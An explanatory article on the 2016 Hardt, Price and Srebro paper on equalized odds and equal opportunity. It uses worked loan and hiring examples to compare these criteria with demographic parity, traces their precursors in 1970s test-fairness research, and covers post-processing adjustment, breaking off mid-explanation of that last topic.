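# Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning: The Hardt, Price and Srebro Criteria for Non-Discriminatory Prediction

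## What problem did the 2016 paper set out to solve?

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), by Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro, is a computer science paper about how to tell whether a predictive model discriminates against a group of people, and how to correct it if it does. Banks, employers and universities use such models to help decide whom to lend to, hire or admit. The paper's main criterion, equalized odds, requires a model to make each kind of mistake equally often in every group. A weaker criterion, equal opportunity, requires only that the model accept people who merit acceptance, such as borrowers who would repay a loan, at the same rate in every group. The authors thought that machine learning still lacked "a vetted methodology" for avoiding discrimination. Several definitions of discrimination already existed, and psychologists had developed a criterion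 very close to equal opportunity more than forty years earlier, for use with employment and college admission tests.

### Predicting who will repay a loan

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from past cases whose outcomes are known. A bank, for example, may have records of its past borrowers. For each borrower, it has features, written X, such as income, debts and years in the current job. It also has the target, Y, the outcome it wants to predict, with Y = 1 if the borrower repaid and Y = 0 if not. A learning algorithm uses these records to find a rule that predicts Y from X, and the bank then applies the rule to new applicants to predict whether they will repay. The bank must not discriminate by group membership, such as race or sex, which is called the protected attribute and written A.

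The rule usually produces a score, R, and a higher score means that repayment is more likely. (Hardt and colleagues' case study examines the FICO score, which American lenders use to judge credit risk.) The bank then picks a threshold t and lends to everyone who scores above it, so the decision Ŷ equals 1 if R > t and 0 otherwise.

The bank can err by lending to someone who defaults or by refusing someone who would have repaid, and the two errors seldom cost the same. Suppose a default costs the bank four times what it earns on a repaid loan. Measured in units of that earning, an applicant who repays with probability p brings an expected gain of p and an expected loss of 4(1 − p), so lending is profitable on average only if p is above 0.8. A bank with different costs would set a different threshold on the same score. Researchers write these costs as a loss function, ℓ(ŷ, y), the cost of deciding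 ŷ when the truth is y, and look for the rule with the lowest average loss. This calculation leaves out the refused applicant's own loss unless someone deliberately includes it.

Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and 50 in group 0 and 80 in group 1 would repay. The bank applies one threshold to everyone and accepts 30 repayers and 5 defaulters from group 0, and 64 repayers and 6 defaulters from group 1. (A real bank would never learn whether the people it refused would have repaid.) Four rates describe the result.

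| Quantity | In words | In symbols | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of the group for whom Y = 1 | Pr(Y = 1 ∣ A = a) | 50% | 80% |
| Selection rate | share of the group that gets the loan | Pr(Ŷ = 1 ∣ A = a) | 35% | 70% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | among those who would repay, the share who get the loan | Pr(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = 1, A = a) | 60% | 80% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | among those who would default, the share who get the loan | Pr(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = 0, A = a) | 10% | 30% |

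Someone who would repay has a 60% chance of getting a loan in group 0 and an 80% chance in group 1, even though the bank applies the same threshold to both groups.

Moving the threshold changes TPR and FPR together. With t above every score the bank lends to nobody and both rates are zero. As t comes down the bank reaches more of the repayers and, unless the score is perfect, more of the defaulters too, until it lends to everybody and both rates are 1. The ROC curve (short for receiver operating characteristic) plots this path, with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical. For group a it consists of the points

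C_a(t) = ( Pr(R > t ∣ A = a, Y = 0), Pr(R > t ∣ A = a, Y = 1) ).

A score that predicts repayment perfectly has a curve through the top left corner, where the bank accepts everyone who would repay and no one who would default. A score that predicts no better than a coin toss has a curve along the diagonal. Hardt and colleagues draw a separate curve for each group because a score may predict repayment better for one group than for another.

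### Why leaving out the protected attribute fails

Hardt and colleagues argue that deleting A from the data before training, which they call "fairness through unawareness", doesn't work because other features carry the same information. They call this redundant encoding. The best-known example is redlining, which predates machine learning. As the Executive Office of the President described it in *Big Data* (2014), American banks drew boundaries around neighbourhoods where they would not lend, and the address served as a proxy for race.

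*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) had made the same point with a subtler example. Deleting the Facebook fields for a user's sex and the sex they are interested in almost surely does not hide that a man is gay, because an informal study had found a way to guess it from the sexual preferences of his male friends. When a company uses months or years of online activity, the data may reveal such a trait without anyone at the company knowing.

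Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, made this concern measurable by asking how well someone could guess A from the remaining features. They scored the guesser by the balanced error rate, the average of the error rates in the two groups. Coin tossing scores 0.5. They proved that a data set allows decisions with badly unequal selection rates exactly when some guesser can achieve a balanced error rate of 1/2 − β/8 or lower, where β is the selection rate of the disadvantaged group. In the loan example β is 0.35, so the threshold is about 0.456. The bank's decisions alone are enough to guess the group this well. Someone who guesses "group 1" for everyone the bank accepts and "group 0" for everyone it refuses is wrong about 35% of group 0 and 30% of group 1, an average of 0.325, which is well below the threshold. The test weakens as β falls towards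 zero, because the threshold then approaches the score for coin tossing.

Deleting A altogether also has a practical drawback, because nobody can compare the true positive rates of two groups without knowing who belongs to which.

### What the field had in 2016

Some of the pressure for a better answer came from government. In its 2014 report the Executive Office of the President concluded that discrimination could be an "inadvertent outcome" of how companies and agencies build and use big data systems. One of its examples was E-Verify, a federal database that employers use to check that new staff may legally work. According to a 2009 evaluation, E-Verify had at first wrongly failed to confirm 0.3% of US citizens and 2.1% of non-citizens, the kind of difference in error rates that the 2016 paper addresses. A second White House report, in May 2016, called for "equal opportunity by design".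 The news site Nextgov, in *White House* (2016), highlighted the report's example of credit scoring, in which phone bills and social media could supply a score for people with no credit history, but could also lower an applicant's score for being linked to others whom ordinary lending had never reached. Hardt and colleagues cite both reports on their first page and credit the phrase to the second.

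The phrase leaves open what a programmer should compute. The most common answer was demographic parity, which demands equal selection rates:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 ∣ A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 ∣ A = 1).

The bank in the example fails demographic parity because it approves 35% of applicants in one group and 70% in the other. Dwork and colleagues and Hardt and colleagues thought demographic parity was a poor definition of fairness, chiefly because a lender can satisfy it while choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other.

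Feldman and colleagues preferred a looser version with a footing in American employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) the US Supreme Court stopped a company from using intelligence tests and high school diplomas, both largely correlated with race, to make hiring decisions. From that case came the doctrine of disparate impact, which covers unintended discrimination through a rule that looks neutral. Federal guidelines of 1978 added a rule of thumb, which the FAA's *Comparison of Three Models for Determining Test Fairness*, a study in which the US aviation regulator tried out fairness definitions on computer-generated data, restates: a procedure has an adverse impact if any group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Feldman and colleagues wrote this "80% rule" as a formula. A data set shows disparate impact if

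Pr(Ŷ = 1 ∣ A = 0) / Pr(Ŷ = 1 ∣ A = 1) ≤ 0.8,

where group 1 is the majority. The example bank scores 0.5. (Hardt and colleagues, summarising this work, print the inequality as the condition for *limiting* disparate impact, which turns it upside down.) The formula is cruder than the law. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that the Supreme Court has resisted any rigid formula and that an employer can defend a disparate impact as a business necessity, and *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) goes further and argues that the rule is not an appropriate test statistic for such a claim at all.

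Demographic parity and the 80% rule both compare whole groups. Dwork and colleagues started from individuals, with the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. Their definition needs a metric d(x, y), a number that states how different two people x and y are for the task at hand. A classifier M assigns each person a probability of each outcome, and it is fair if

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

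for every pair, where D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. If two applicants are at distance 0.1 and one has a 70% chance of a loan, the other's chance must lie between 60% and 80%. Given the metric, a standard optimisation method (a linear program) finds the fair classifier with the lowest loss.

Dwork and colleagues call justifying the availability of the similarity metric d one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. They imagined that a regulator might impose a metric or a civil rights organisation might propose one. They expected comparisons between people from different groups to need human insight as well as data, which is a problem because a charge of discrimination depends on those comparisons. Later work in this line has tended to assume that a metric is available. *Metric-Fair Prompting* (2025), for instance, starts with a domain that already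 has one.

Hardt, who co-wrote both papers, took a different approach with Price and Srebro in 2016. Their criteria require only the joint statistics of A, Y and the prediction, with no metric and no inspection of the features. The recorded outcome Y replaces the metric, so two applicants count as alike if both would have repaid. This makes the criteria easy to check, but also heavily dependent on Y.

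### The older literature on fair tests

Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace a burst of research between 1966 and 1976 that had already covered much the same definitions. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 had outlawed discrimination by larger employers and by institutions receiving federal money, and people immediately asked whether the tests used in hiring and admissions broke the new law. A test score corresponds to R, and later success in the job or at college corresponds to Y, so the mathematics carries over almost unchanged.

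T. Anne Cleary, who worked at a testing company, gave the first quantitative definition of test bias. She called a test biased if predictions from a single regression line for everyone are consistently too high or too low for some group. Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that fairness depends on how an institution uses the scores, and proposed that the number of people selected from each group should be proportional to the number who succeed. The example bank also fails Thorndike's condition, with 35 acceptances for 50 repayers in group 0 and 70 for 80 in group 1. In the same year, Richard Darlington showed that Cleary's and Thorndike's conditions conflict except in special cases. Hutchinson and Mitchell see the arguments of that decade as a forerunner of the 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending.

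Nancy Cole then stated the equal-TPR condition. Hutchinson and Mitchell date it to 1973 and call it identical to equality of opportunity in the sense of the 2016 paper. In fact it was in print a little earlier, and under nearly the same name. Cole, in *Bias in Selection*, a research report that the American College Testing Program (ACT) issued in 1972, sets out an "equal opportunity model" on which selection is fair when

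Pr₁(X > X₁ ∣ Y > Y_p) = Pr₂(X > X₂ ∣ Y > Y_p).

In Cole's notation, X is the test score rather than the features, X₁ and X₂ are the cut-offs for the two groups, and Y_p is the level of later performance that counts as success. Apart from notation, Cole's condition is the 2016 definition. The FAA study credits the same condition to Darlington. There is some basis for this, because Cole notes in a footnote that the model satisfies one of Darlington's correlation formulas, though its rationale is different.

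Cole's rationale also resembles that of the 2016 paper. If an institution selects the applicants with the best predicted performance, a group for which the test predicts poorly may face a higher cut-off, because weak prediction pulls each member's forecast towards the group average and members need a higher score to rise above it. Cole thought the institution should bear the burden of the test's weakness instead of these applicants. Hardt and colleagues likewise present their criteria as a way to shift the burden of poor prediction from disadvantaged groups to the decision maker.

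Equalized odds also has a precursor. In 1976, Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick considered an equivalent criterion, equal true positive and true negative rates, but did not recommend it. They believed that it required equal base rates. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that this was a mistake.

After 1976 the research nearly stopped. The criteria contradicted one another, and nobody had found a technical reason to choose among them. The FAA study, for example, used 100 simulated samples of 1,000 people to compare Thorndike's condition, equal TPR, and equal success rates among those selected. It found no compelling statistical reason to prefer any of them. In 2001, Cole judged the results of the whole effort disappointing.

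Neither the definition of equal opportunity nor the idea of separate cut-offs was new in 2016. Cole had already explained how to find the two cut-offs by trial and error from printed tables, assuming that scores and performance follow a bivariate normal distribution and that the number of places is fixed. Hardt, Price and Srebro dropped both assumptions. Their procedure works with any trained model and any weighting of the two types of error, and it handles equalized odds as well as equal opportunity. They also proved results about how much predictive performance is lost. They mention neither Cole nor Petersen and Novick in their related-work section.

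### Authors, versions and later standing

When the paper appeared, Hardt was at Google, Price at the University of Texas at Austin and Srebro at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. Price had done part of the work at OpenAI. The paper exists as a longer manuscript, dated October 11, 2016, and a shorter conference paper in the proceedings of NIPS 2016, a machine learning conference held in Barcelona. In the shorter version, Hardt, Price and Srebro urge readers to consult the longer one instead.

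The long version adds a result about the limits of the whole approach. Two situations that most people would judge differently can produce the same statistics, so no test based on those statistics can distinguish them. The conference version also contains a mistake that could mislead anyone implementing the method. Its passage on adjusting a yes-or-no predictor gives the condition for equal opportunity as equal false positive rates, but the paper's own definition requires equal true positive rates.

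The names caught on quickly. Two years later, Hutchinson and Mitchell matched criteria from the 1970s to their modern equivalents. They called Cole's "equality of opportunity" and Petersen and Novick's "equalized odds", citing the 2016 paper for both.

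## What do equalized odds and equal opportunity require, and how do they differ from demographic parity?

### Equalized odds

A predictor satisfies equalized odds if its decision Ŷ is independent of the protected attribute A, given the true outcome Y. Hardt and colleagues chose this general wording so that the definition would cover outcomes and groups with any number of values. For a yes-or-no decision and two groups, it comes down to two equations:

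Pr(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = 1, A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = 1, A = 1)

Pr(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = 0, A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = 0, A = 1)

The top line equates the true positive rates and the bottom line equates the false positive rates. Among people who would repay a loan, both groups have the same chance of getting one, and the same is true among people who would default. The bank in the earlier example violates both equations, since its true positive rates are 60% and 80% and its false positive rates are 10% and 30%.

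Equalized odds allows decisions to be correlated with group membership, but only through the outcome. If more people in group 1 would repay, the bank may lend to more of them, but it may not count membership itself in an applicant's favour. An ordinary statistical model trained on data in which group 1 repays more often tends to do this. It raises its forecast for everyone in the group, including people who would default, which increases both the group's true positive rate and its false positive rate. Equalized odds also rules out a model that predicts well for the majority and badly for everyone else.

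A bank can satisfy equalized odds without predicting accurately, by lending to everybody, lending to nobody or tossing a coin, so the criterion is useful only as a constraint on the search for a good predictor. A perfect predictor also satisfies it, because its true positive rate is 1 and its false positive rate is 0 in every group.

A score R satisfies equalized odds if it is independent of A given Y. Repayers in the two groups then have the same distribution of scores, and so do defaulters. Any decision rule that uses only such a score, including a single threshold, also satisfies equalized odds. The groups' ROC curves must agree at every threshold t, so that C₀(t) = C₁(t). Having the same shape is not enough. If a scoring firm added 50 points to every score in group 1, that group's curve would look the same, because the order of people within the group would not change, but a threshold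 of 620 would fall at a different point on it. The condition on scores is also stricter than the condition on decisions, since a lender's decisions may satisfy equalized odds at the one threshold it uses and fail at all the others.

### Equal opportunity and the "advantaged" outcome

Equal opportunity keeps only the equation for people with Y = 1:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = 1, A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = 1, A = 1)

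Equal opportunity places no condition on people who would default, so a bank could lend to 80% of repayers in each group but to 10% of defaulters in one group and 30% in the other. Whether this wrongs anyone depends on whether people who would default have any claim to a loan. Because equal opportunity is weaker than equalized odds, it lets the bank make more use of its score's accuracy in each group and usually reduces profit less.

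Equal opportunity protects only the people with Y = 1, so somebody has to decide which outcome that is. Hardt and colleagues call it the "advantaged" outcome. The choice does not affect equalized odds, because swapping the labels 0 and 1 only swaps its two equations, but it does change what equal opportunity requires. If the bank's risk department follows the common convention of writing Y = 1 for a default and Ŷ = 1 for a predicted default, the "true positive rate" becomes the share of defaulters whom the bank turns away. The bank could then turn away 90% of defaulters in both groups, pass a test for equal true positive rates, and still accept 80% of repayers in one group and only 50% in the other. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, note that this reversal often causes confusion. With a score such as COMPAS,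 where 1 usually stands for reoffending, the people who deserve the favourable decision are those with Y = 0, and the condition that protects them is equal false positive rates.

The paper's examples of an advantaged outcome are "not defaulting on a loan", "admission to a college" and "receiving a promotion". These are a little odd together, because repaying a loan is something the applicant does, while admission and promotion are decisions an institution makes. If Y records past admissions, equal opportunity only requires a model to treat groups equally among the people an earlier committee would have admitted, and any prejudice that committee had becomes part of the standard. Cole's condition avoids this problem because it defines success by later performance.

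### Equal selection rates can hide unequal treatment

Demographic parity does not depend on the true outcome Y, so an employer can select two groups at equal rates while treating their qualified members differently. Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply, and 500 in each group are qualified.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants accepted (TPR) | 400 of 500 (80%) | 350 of 500 (70%) |
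| Unqualified applicants accepted (FPR) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 150 of 500 (30%) |
| All applicants accepted (selection rate) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |
| Qualified applicants refused | 100 | 150 |

The decisions satisfy demographic parity exactly, but the employer rejects 30% of qualified applicants in group 1 and 20% in group 0. An auditor who looked only at selection rates would miss this difference. Compared with group 0, 50 more places in group 1 went to unqualified applicants instead of qualified ones. The decisions violate both equal opportunity and equalized odds.

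Following Dwork and colleagues, Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to demographic parity. The first is that it allows careless selection in one group. This can happen without the employer intending any harm, because a model trained on few past cases from group 1 may predict badly for that group. Barocas and colleagues add that a shortage of data hurts one group in particular only when the groups differ in what predicts success. If the same features predicted success in both groups, data from group 0 would be just as informative about group 1.

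Dwork and colleagues imagine such a difference. In one culture the most talented students go into science and engineering and the less talented go into finance, and in the other culture the reverse is true. An organisation that knows only the second culture, and ignores which group a student comes from, will look for talent among economics students. It will then pick the wrong people from the first culture, even if it takes equal proportions from both.

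Careless selection also makes members of group 1 appear to do worse at the job later, because in the table only 70% of those hired from the group are qualified, against 80% of those hired from group 0. Dwork and colleagues worry that an employer might do this on purpose, choosing unqualified people from a group to justify refusing the group in future. They also report a milder variant, in which certain firms whose auditors count interviews with minority candidates interview enough of them but take less care to invite the strongest. Barocas and colleagues compare the problem to the "glass cliff", the finding that companies are more likely to appoint women and people of colour as chief executive when the company is already struggling. If the company then does badly, a white man is likely to replace them.

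Equalized odds removes the problem in the table because the employer must reject qualified applicants at the same rate in both groups, and must also accept unqualified applicants at the same rate. Equal opportunity imposes only the first requirement. The employer could satisfy it by accepting 80% of qualified applicants in both groups, but 20% of unqualified applicants in group 0 and 60% in group 1. Only 57% of the people hired from group 1 would then be qualified, compared with 80% from group 0, which is a worse track record than before.

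Dwork and colleagues also objected that equal selection rates for whole groups need not hold for their subgroups. An advertiser could show a product to equal shares of two groups, but pick people likely to want it in one group and people who almost certainly would not in the other. The objection applies equally to the 2016 criteria. A lender with equal true positive rates for men and women may still reject creditworthy older women far more often than creditworthy younger women.

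### Demographic parity forbids the perfect predictor

The other objection is that demographic parity rules out a perfect predictor when base rates differ. In the earlier loan example, 50 of 100 applicants in group 0 would repay and 80 of 100 in group 1. A bank that could foresee every outcome would lend to exactly those people, and its selection rates of 50% and 80% would violate demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues think such a predictor "can hardly be considered discriminatory", because it only matches the actual outcomes.

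To equalize its selection rates, this bank would have to refuse some repayers in group 1, lend to some defaulters in group 0, or both. If the bank accepts q people from each group, it makes at least |50 − q| mistakes in group 0 and at least |80 − q| in group 1. For any q, these add up to at least 30 mistakes among the 200 applicants. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) cites a general result by Han Zhao and Geoffrey Gordon that when base rates differ, a classifier that satisfies demographic parity must make a large error on at least one group.

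The objection also applies to real lenders, whose predictors are imperfect, because demographic parity stops them from using some of the improvement when their information gets better. Equalized odds and equal opportunity always allow a perfect predictor, and Hardt and colleagues consider it a main advantage of their approach that the criteria become easier to meet as a predictor becomes more accurate. The argument depends on Y being a fair measure of who ought to be accepted, so a perfect predictor will not reassure someone who thinks the outcomes themselves are the product of injustice.

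### How the gap in selection rates depends on base rates

A short calculation connects demographic parity to equalized odds. Write p_a for the base rate of group a. Everyone whom the lender accepts is either a repayer or a defaulter, so the selection rate is

Pr(Ŷ = 1 ∣ A = a) = p_a × TPR_a + (1 − p_a) × FPR_a.

Under equalized odds, TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, and the formula becomes

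Pr(Ŷ = 1 ∣ A = a) = FPR + p_a × (TPR − FPR).

Subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's leaves

selection gap = |p₀ − p₁| × |TPR − FPR|.

Suppose two groups have base rates of repayment of 50% and 20%, and the lender accepts 70% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in each. The selection rates are 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 50% and 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 38%. The 12-point gap between them is the 30-point gap in base rates multiplied by 0.4, the difference between the acceptance rates for repayers and defaulters.

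The factor TPR − FPR measures how strongly the decision is associated with the outcome. It is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect predictor. Under equalized odds, a better predictor therefore produces a wider gap in selection rates, up to a maximum equal to the difference in base rates, which a perfect predictor reaches. The bank in the first example selected 35% of one group and 70% of the other. This 35-point gap exceeds the 30-point difference in base rates, so we can tell that the bank violates equalized odds without checking its error rates.

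A predictor can satisfy both equalized odds and demographic parity only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictor's TPR equals its FPR. In the second case the predictor is useless, because it accepts people who would default as often as people who would repay. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) extends the result to scores. If base rates differ, a score that is independent of A, both overall and given Y, carries no information about Y.

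Bargh and colleagues reach the same conclusion using a hypothetical mortgage lender. It has 6,000 applicants who have worked for many years, of whom 2,000 would repay on time, and 2,000 young workers, of whom 200 would, so the base rates of on-time repayment are 33% and 10%. They compare four ways the lender could operate.

| Operating point | TPR, experienced / young | FPR, experienced / young | Selection rate, experienced / young |
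|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% |
| B | 70% / 70% | 30% / 30% | 43% / 34% |
| C | 70% / 70% | 10% / 26% | 30% / 30% |
| D | 45% / 80% | 30% / 30% | 35% / 35% |

Only point A satisfies all the criteria, but there the lender's decisions are no better than random selection. Point B satisfies equalized odds but not demographic parity. Point C satisfies both demographic parity and equal opportunity, so those two criteria are compatible even when base rates differ. However, at point C the lender approves young workers who would not repay on time at more than twice the rate of experienced workers who would not. At point D the lender has equal selection rates and equal false positive rates, but it approves 80% of the young workers who would repay and only 45% of the experienced ones.

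Bargh and colleagues also draw the conflict as a picture. If a lender selects a share q of a group with base rate p, the group's two rates must lie on the line

TPR = (1 − 1/p) × FPR + q/p.

In the mortgage example, this line has a slope of −2 for experienced workers and −9 for young ones. The two lines cross only where TPR and FPR both equal q, which is on the diagonal of the ROC plot, where prediction is no better than chance. Suppose a score predicts equally well for both groups, so that they share one ROC curve above the diagonal. The two lines meet this curve at different points. To equalize selection rates, the lender must use a lower threshold for the group with the lower base rate, which gives that group a higher true positive rate and a higher false positive rate.

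Bargh and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone who relies on demographic parity check the base rates first. Their advice is aimed at Dutch practice, where official guidance on profiling recommends comparing selection rates without mentioning error rates. That comparison can mislead an analyst, because groups can have equal selection rates but unequal error rates, or the reverse. Analysts often use demographic parity because they have no outcome data, which they would also need to calculate base rates, so Bargh and colleagues suggest looking for an estimate of those rates.

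Their other conclusion is that when base rates differ and a decision maker needs both criteria, only random selection is left. This is true if both must hold exactly, but nobody measures these rates exactly, and Matsui Smola and Smola show how much a little tolerance buys. Let ε be the gap in selection rates, and let ρ be the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. Then in each group

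|TPR − FPR| ≤ (ε + ρ) / |p₀ − p₁|.

The effect depends heavily on the population. In a standard data set on American incomes, the shares of men and women who earn more than $50,000 differ by 19.9 percentage points. If ε and ρ may each be at most 2 points, TPR can exceed FPR by no more than 20 points, so the predictor is poor. In Californian census data, the shares of white and non-white respondents with high incomes differ by only 8.6 points, and under the same limits TPR can exceed FPR by up to 47 points.

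Matsui Smola and Smola also use the selection-rate identity to put a floor under the number of mistakes. Let p be the base rate of the whole population. For any decision that satisfies equalized odds,

Pr(Ŷ ≠ Y) ≥ min(p, 1 − p) × (1 − selection gap / |p₀ − p₁|).

The proof starts from the error rate, p(1 − TPR) + (1 − p)FPR. Replacing both p and 1 − p with the smaller of the two cannot raise it, so the error rate is at least min(p, 1 − p) × (1 − |TPR − FPR|). The identity then lets us replace |TPR − FPR| with the ratio of the two gaps.

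The term min(p, 1 − p) is the error rate of someone who ignores the evidence and always guesses the more common outcome. If the two groups with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2 are equally large, p is 0.35, and a lender that refuses everyone is wrong 35% of the time. With a selection gap of 12 points, the lower bound on the error rate is 0.35 × (1 − 0.12/0.3) = 21%. The lender that accepts 70% of repayers and 30% of defaulters is wrong 30% of the time, 9 points above the bound. A lender with a true positive rate of 40% and a false positive rate of zero has the same selection gap and an error rate of exactly 21%. If a regulator asked for the gap to shrink to 6 points, with equalized odds still in force, every lender would be wrong at least 28% of the time.

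The bound holds for every population, so it is often loose. It covers only decisions that satisfy equalized odds, so it doesn't apply to a lender that follows only equal opportunity. It also counts every mistake equally, whereas a bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a good loan would weight bad approvals and bad rejections differently.

### The case for demographic parity

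The most practical argument for demographic parity is that it needs no outcome data. A lender doesn't find out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it has to estimate its true positive rate. Bargh and colleagues point out that many Dutch studies of fairness use selection rates because reliable outcome data are scarce in practice. Even when outcomes are available, flawed or biased measurement can make Y untrustworthy, and the survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends demographic parity for such cases. Hardt and colleagues also warn that the measurement of Y may be biased, and that choosing a reliable target requires knowledge of the field.

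Barocas and colleagues describe other defenders of demographic parity, who hold that all groups have an equal claim to acceptance, so an institution should allocate places in proportion to each group's size. On this view, everyone has an equal claim to the favourable decision under demographic parity, whereas equalized odds uses Y as the measure of merit and recognises an equal claim only among people with the same Y. One intermediate position is conditional demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates among people who share some legitimate characteristic, such as their level of education.

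Which view is more plausible depends partly on what is being given out. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) derives conditional demographic parity from the principle that people in different groups who share the legitimate characteristic should benefit equally on average. The derivation works if the value of each result does not depend on group membership, and if being selected is worth the same to a person whatever their true outcome. The second condition seems to fit a free museum ticket, but it fits a loan poorly, because a borrower who defaults may end up worse off than if the bank had said no. If only the people who repay benefit from borrowing, it makes more sense to compare repayers in one group with repayers in another, as equal opportunity does.

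Dwork and colleagues, who supplied the objections to demographic parity, also describe a case in which its absence does harm. In a population of 1,000 with a minority of 100, 90 members of the minority and 90 members of the majority have low credit scores. A lender offers better terms to people with high scores and ordinary terms to the rest. If it wants to get rid of the minority, it can replace the ordinary offer with a message hostile enough to drive customers away. It then loses 90% of the minority and only 10% of the majority, while treating everyone with a similar credit score alike. Equalized odds would not block this scheme if the people with high scores were exactly those who would repay, because making real offers only to them would be perfect prediction, which satisfies equalized odds. Demographic parity would block it by requiring the lender to make real offers to equal shares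 of both groups.

Demographic parity can also serve as a form of redistribution, and Dwork and colleagues developed a way to use it for what they call "fair affirmative action". Their method first matches each member of the disadvantaged group to members of the other group. The matches must cover the other group evenly, pair people who are as alike as possible, and be similar for similar members of the disadvantaged group. The method then finds a good decision rule for the other group, taking account of the losses on both groups, and gives each member of the disadvantaged group the treatment of the people they match. The two groups then have almost equal selection rates, and similar people within each group still receive similar treatment.

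This largely answers the objection about careless selection, because an employer can no longer fill its quota with whichever members of the group it likes. The objection remains strong against demographic parity without a rule for choosing within groups. However, the method needs the similarity metric that Dwork and colleagues found so hard to justify. They connect the method with one philosophy behind affirmative action, which holds that existing measures miss potential that people lacked the resources to develop. If that is right, an institution should compare the strongest members of a disadvantaged group with the strongest members of the other group, even if their scores are lower.

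Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, examine when such reasoning works. They distinguish four things in a hiring decision: a person's innate potential, the abilities they have developed by the time they apply, the evidence of those abilities in a CV or interview, and the decision. Differences between groups can arise at each stage. Schools and parents' income and connections affect how far people develop their potential, which Hertweck and colleagues call life's bias. CVs may then understate one group's abilities, which is measurement bias. An earlier framework by Sorelle Friedler and others treated potential and developed ability as one.

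The distinction matters because the two biases support demographic parity in different ways. If groups are equally able and only the measurements differ, equal selection rates correct an error, and the employer loses nothing. In Friedler's framework, this is the only case in which demographic parity is guaranteed not to discriminate. If an unjust upbringing has left one group less able to do the job, equal selection rates instead compensate people for an injustice, and the employer bears the loss. Hertweck and colleagues conclude that the origin of group differences cannot alone determine whether to require demographic parity. They construct two counterexamples to the rule that it should be required exactly when the differences come from unjust disparities or measurement error.

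*Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) accepts that historical injustice may justify demographic parity in some cases but not in others. It favors accounting for the harm from past injustice in other measures of fairness, partly because a classifier forced to equalize selection rates without enough information about people may treat individuals unfairly.

Untrustworthy outcomes remain a problem under demographic parity. An employer can check it without using Y, but the model that ranks the applicants learned from Y. If the recorded outcomes are bad, equal selection rates will give each group its share of places, but a faulty ranking will still determine who in each group gets them. Barocas and colleagues suggest that where people cannot agree on an adequate target, it may be right to stop using supervised learning for that decision.

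## How is an existing predictor adjusted to meet the criteria?

An employer that trusts its outcome data may still find that its model violates equalized odds. It could train a new model with a fairness condition built in. Hardt and colleagues instead propose keeping the model and changing only the decisions that follow from its output. This approach, called post-processing, suits an organisation that has a complicated training system, or one that buys its scores from another firm and cannot retrain the model.

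The adjusted rule Ỹ is a possibly randomized function of only the model's output R and the applicant's group A. Hardt and colleagues call such a rule a derived predictor. The employer can design the rule from aggregate counts of how often each combination of output, group and outcome occurred in past data, and can apply it to a new applicant using only the output and the group.

### Adjusting a yes-or-no decision

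If the model's output is already a decision Ŷ, a derived predictor can distinguish only four kinds of applicant: those the model would accept and those it would refuse, in each of two groups. Four probabilities therefore describe the whole rule, two for each group. Let k be the chance that the employer keeps an acceptance, and c the chance that it turns a refusal into an acceptance. A qualified applicant can then get the job in two ways, and the same is true of an unqualified one, so the group's new rates are

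new TPR = k × TPR + c × (1 − TPR)

new FPR = k × FPR + c × (1 − FPR).

If k = 1 and c = 0, the employer follows the model and the group stays at its original point on the ROC plot. If both are 0, the employer refuses everybody and the group moves to (0, 0). If both are 1, the employer accepts everybody and the group moves to (1, 1). If k = 0 and c = 1, the employer reverses every decision of the model and the group moves to (1 − FPR, 1 − TPR). All other settings are mixtures of these four, so the points that the group can reach fill a four-sided polygon with these corners. To reach a point above the polygon, the employer would need information that Ŷ does not contain.

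Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so that point must lie in both polygons. The employer wants the point with the lowest expected loss. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected loss is

ℓ(1,0) × Pr(Y = 0) × FPR + ℓ(0,1) × Pr(Y = 1) × (1 − TPR).

The loss and the fairness conditions are linear in the four probabilities, so minimizing the loss is a linear program, a standard problem that software solves almost instantly. There is always an optimal solution at a corner of the permitted region. Each additional group adds two probabilities and one polygon.

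In the earlier hiring example, half of the 1,000 applicants in each group are qualified, and the employer's decisions put group 0 at (0.2, 0.8) and group 1 at (0.3, 0.7). The decisions are correct for 800 applicants in group 0 and 700 in group 1, or 75% overall. Suppose the employer uses 0-1 loss, which counts every mistake equally.

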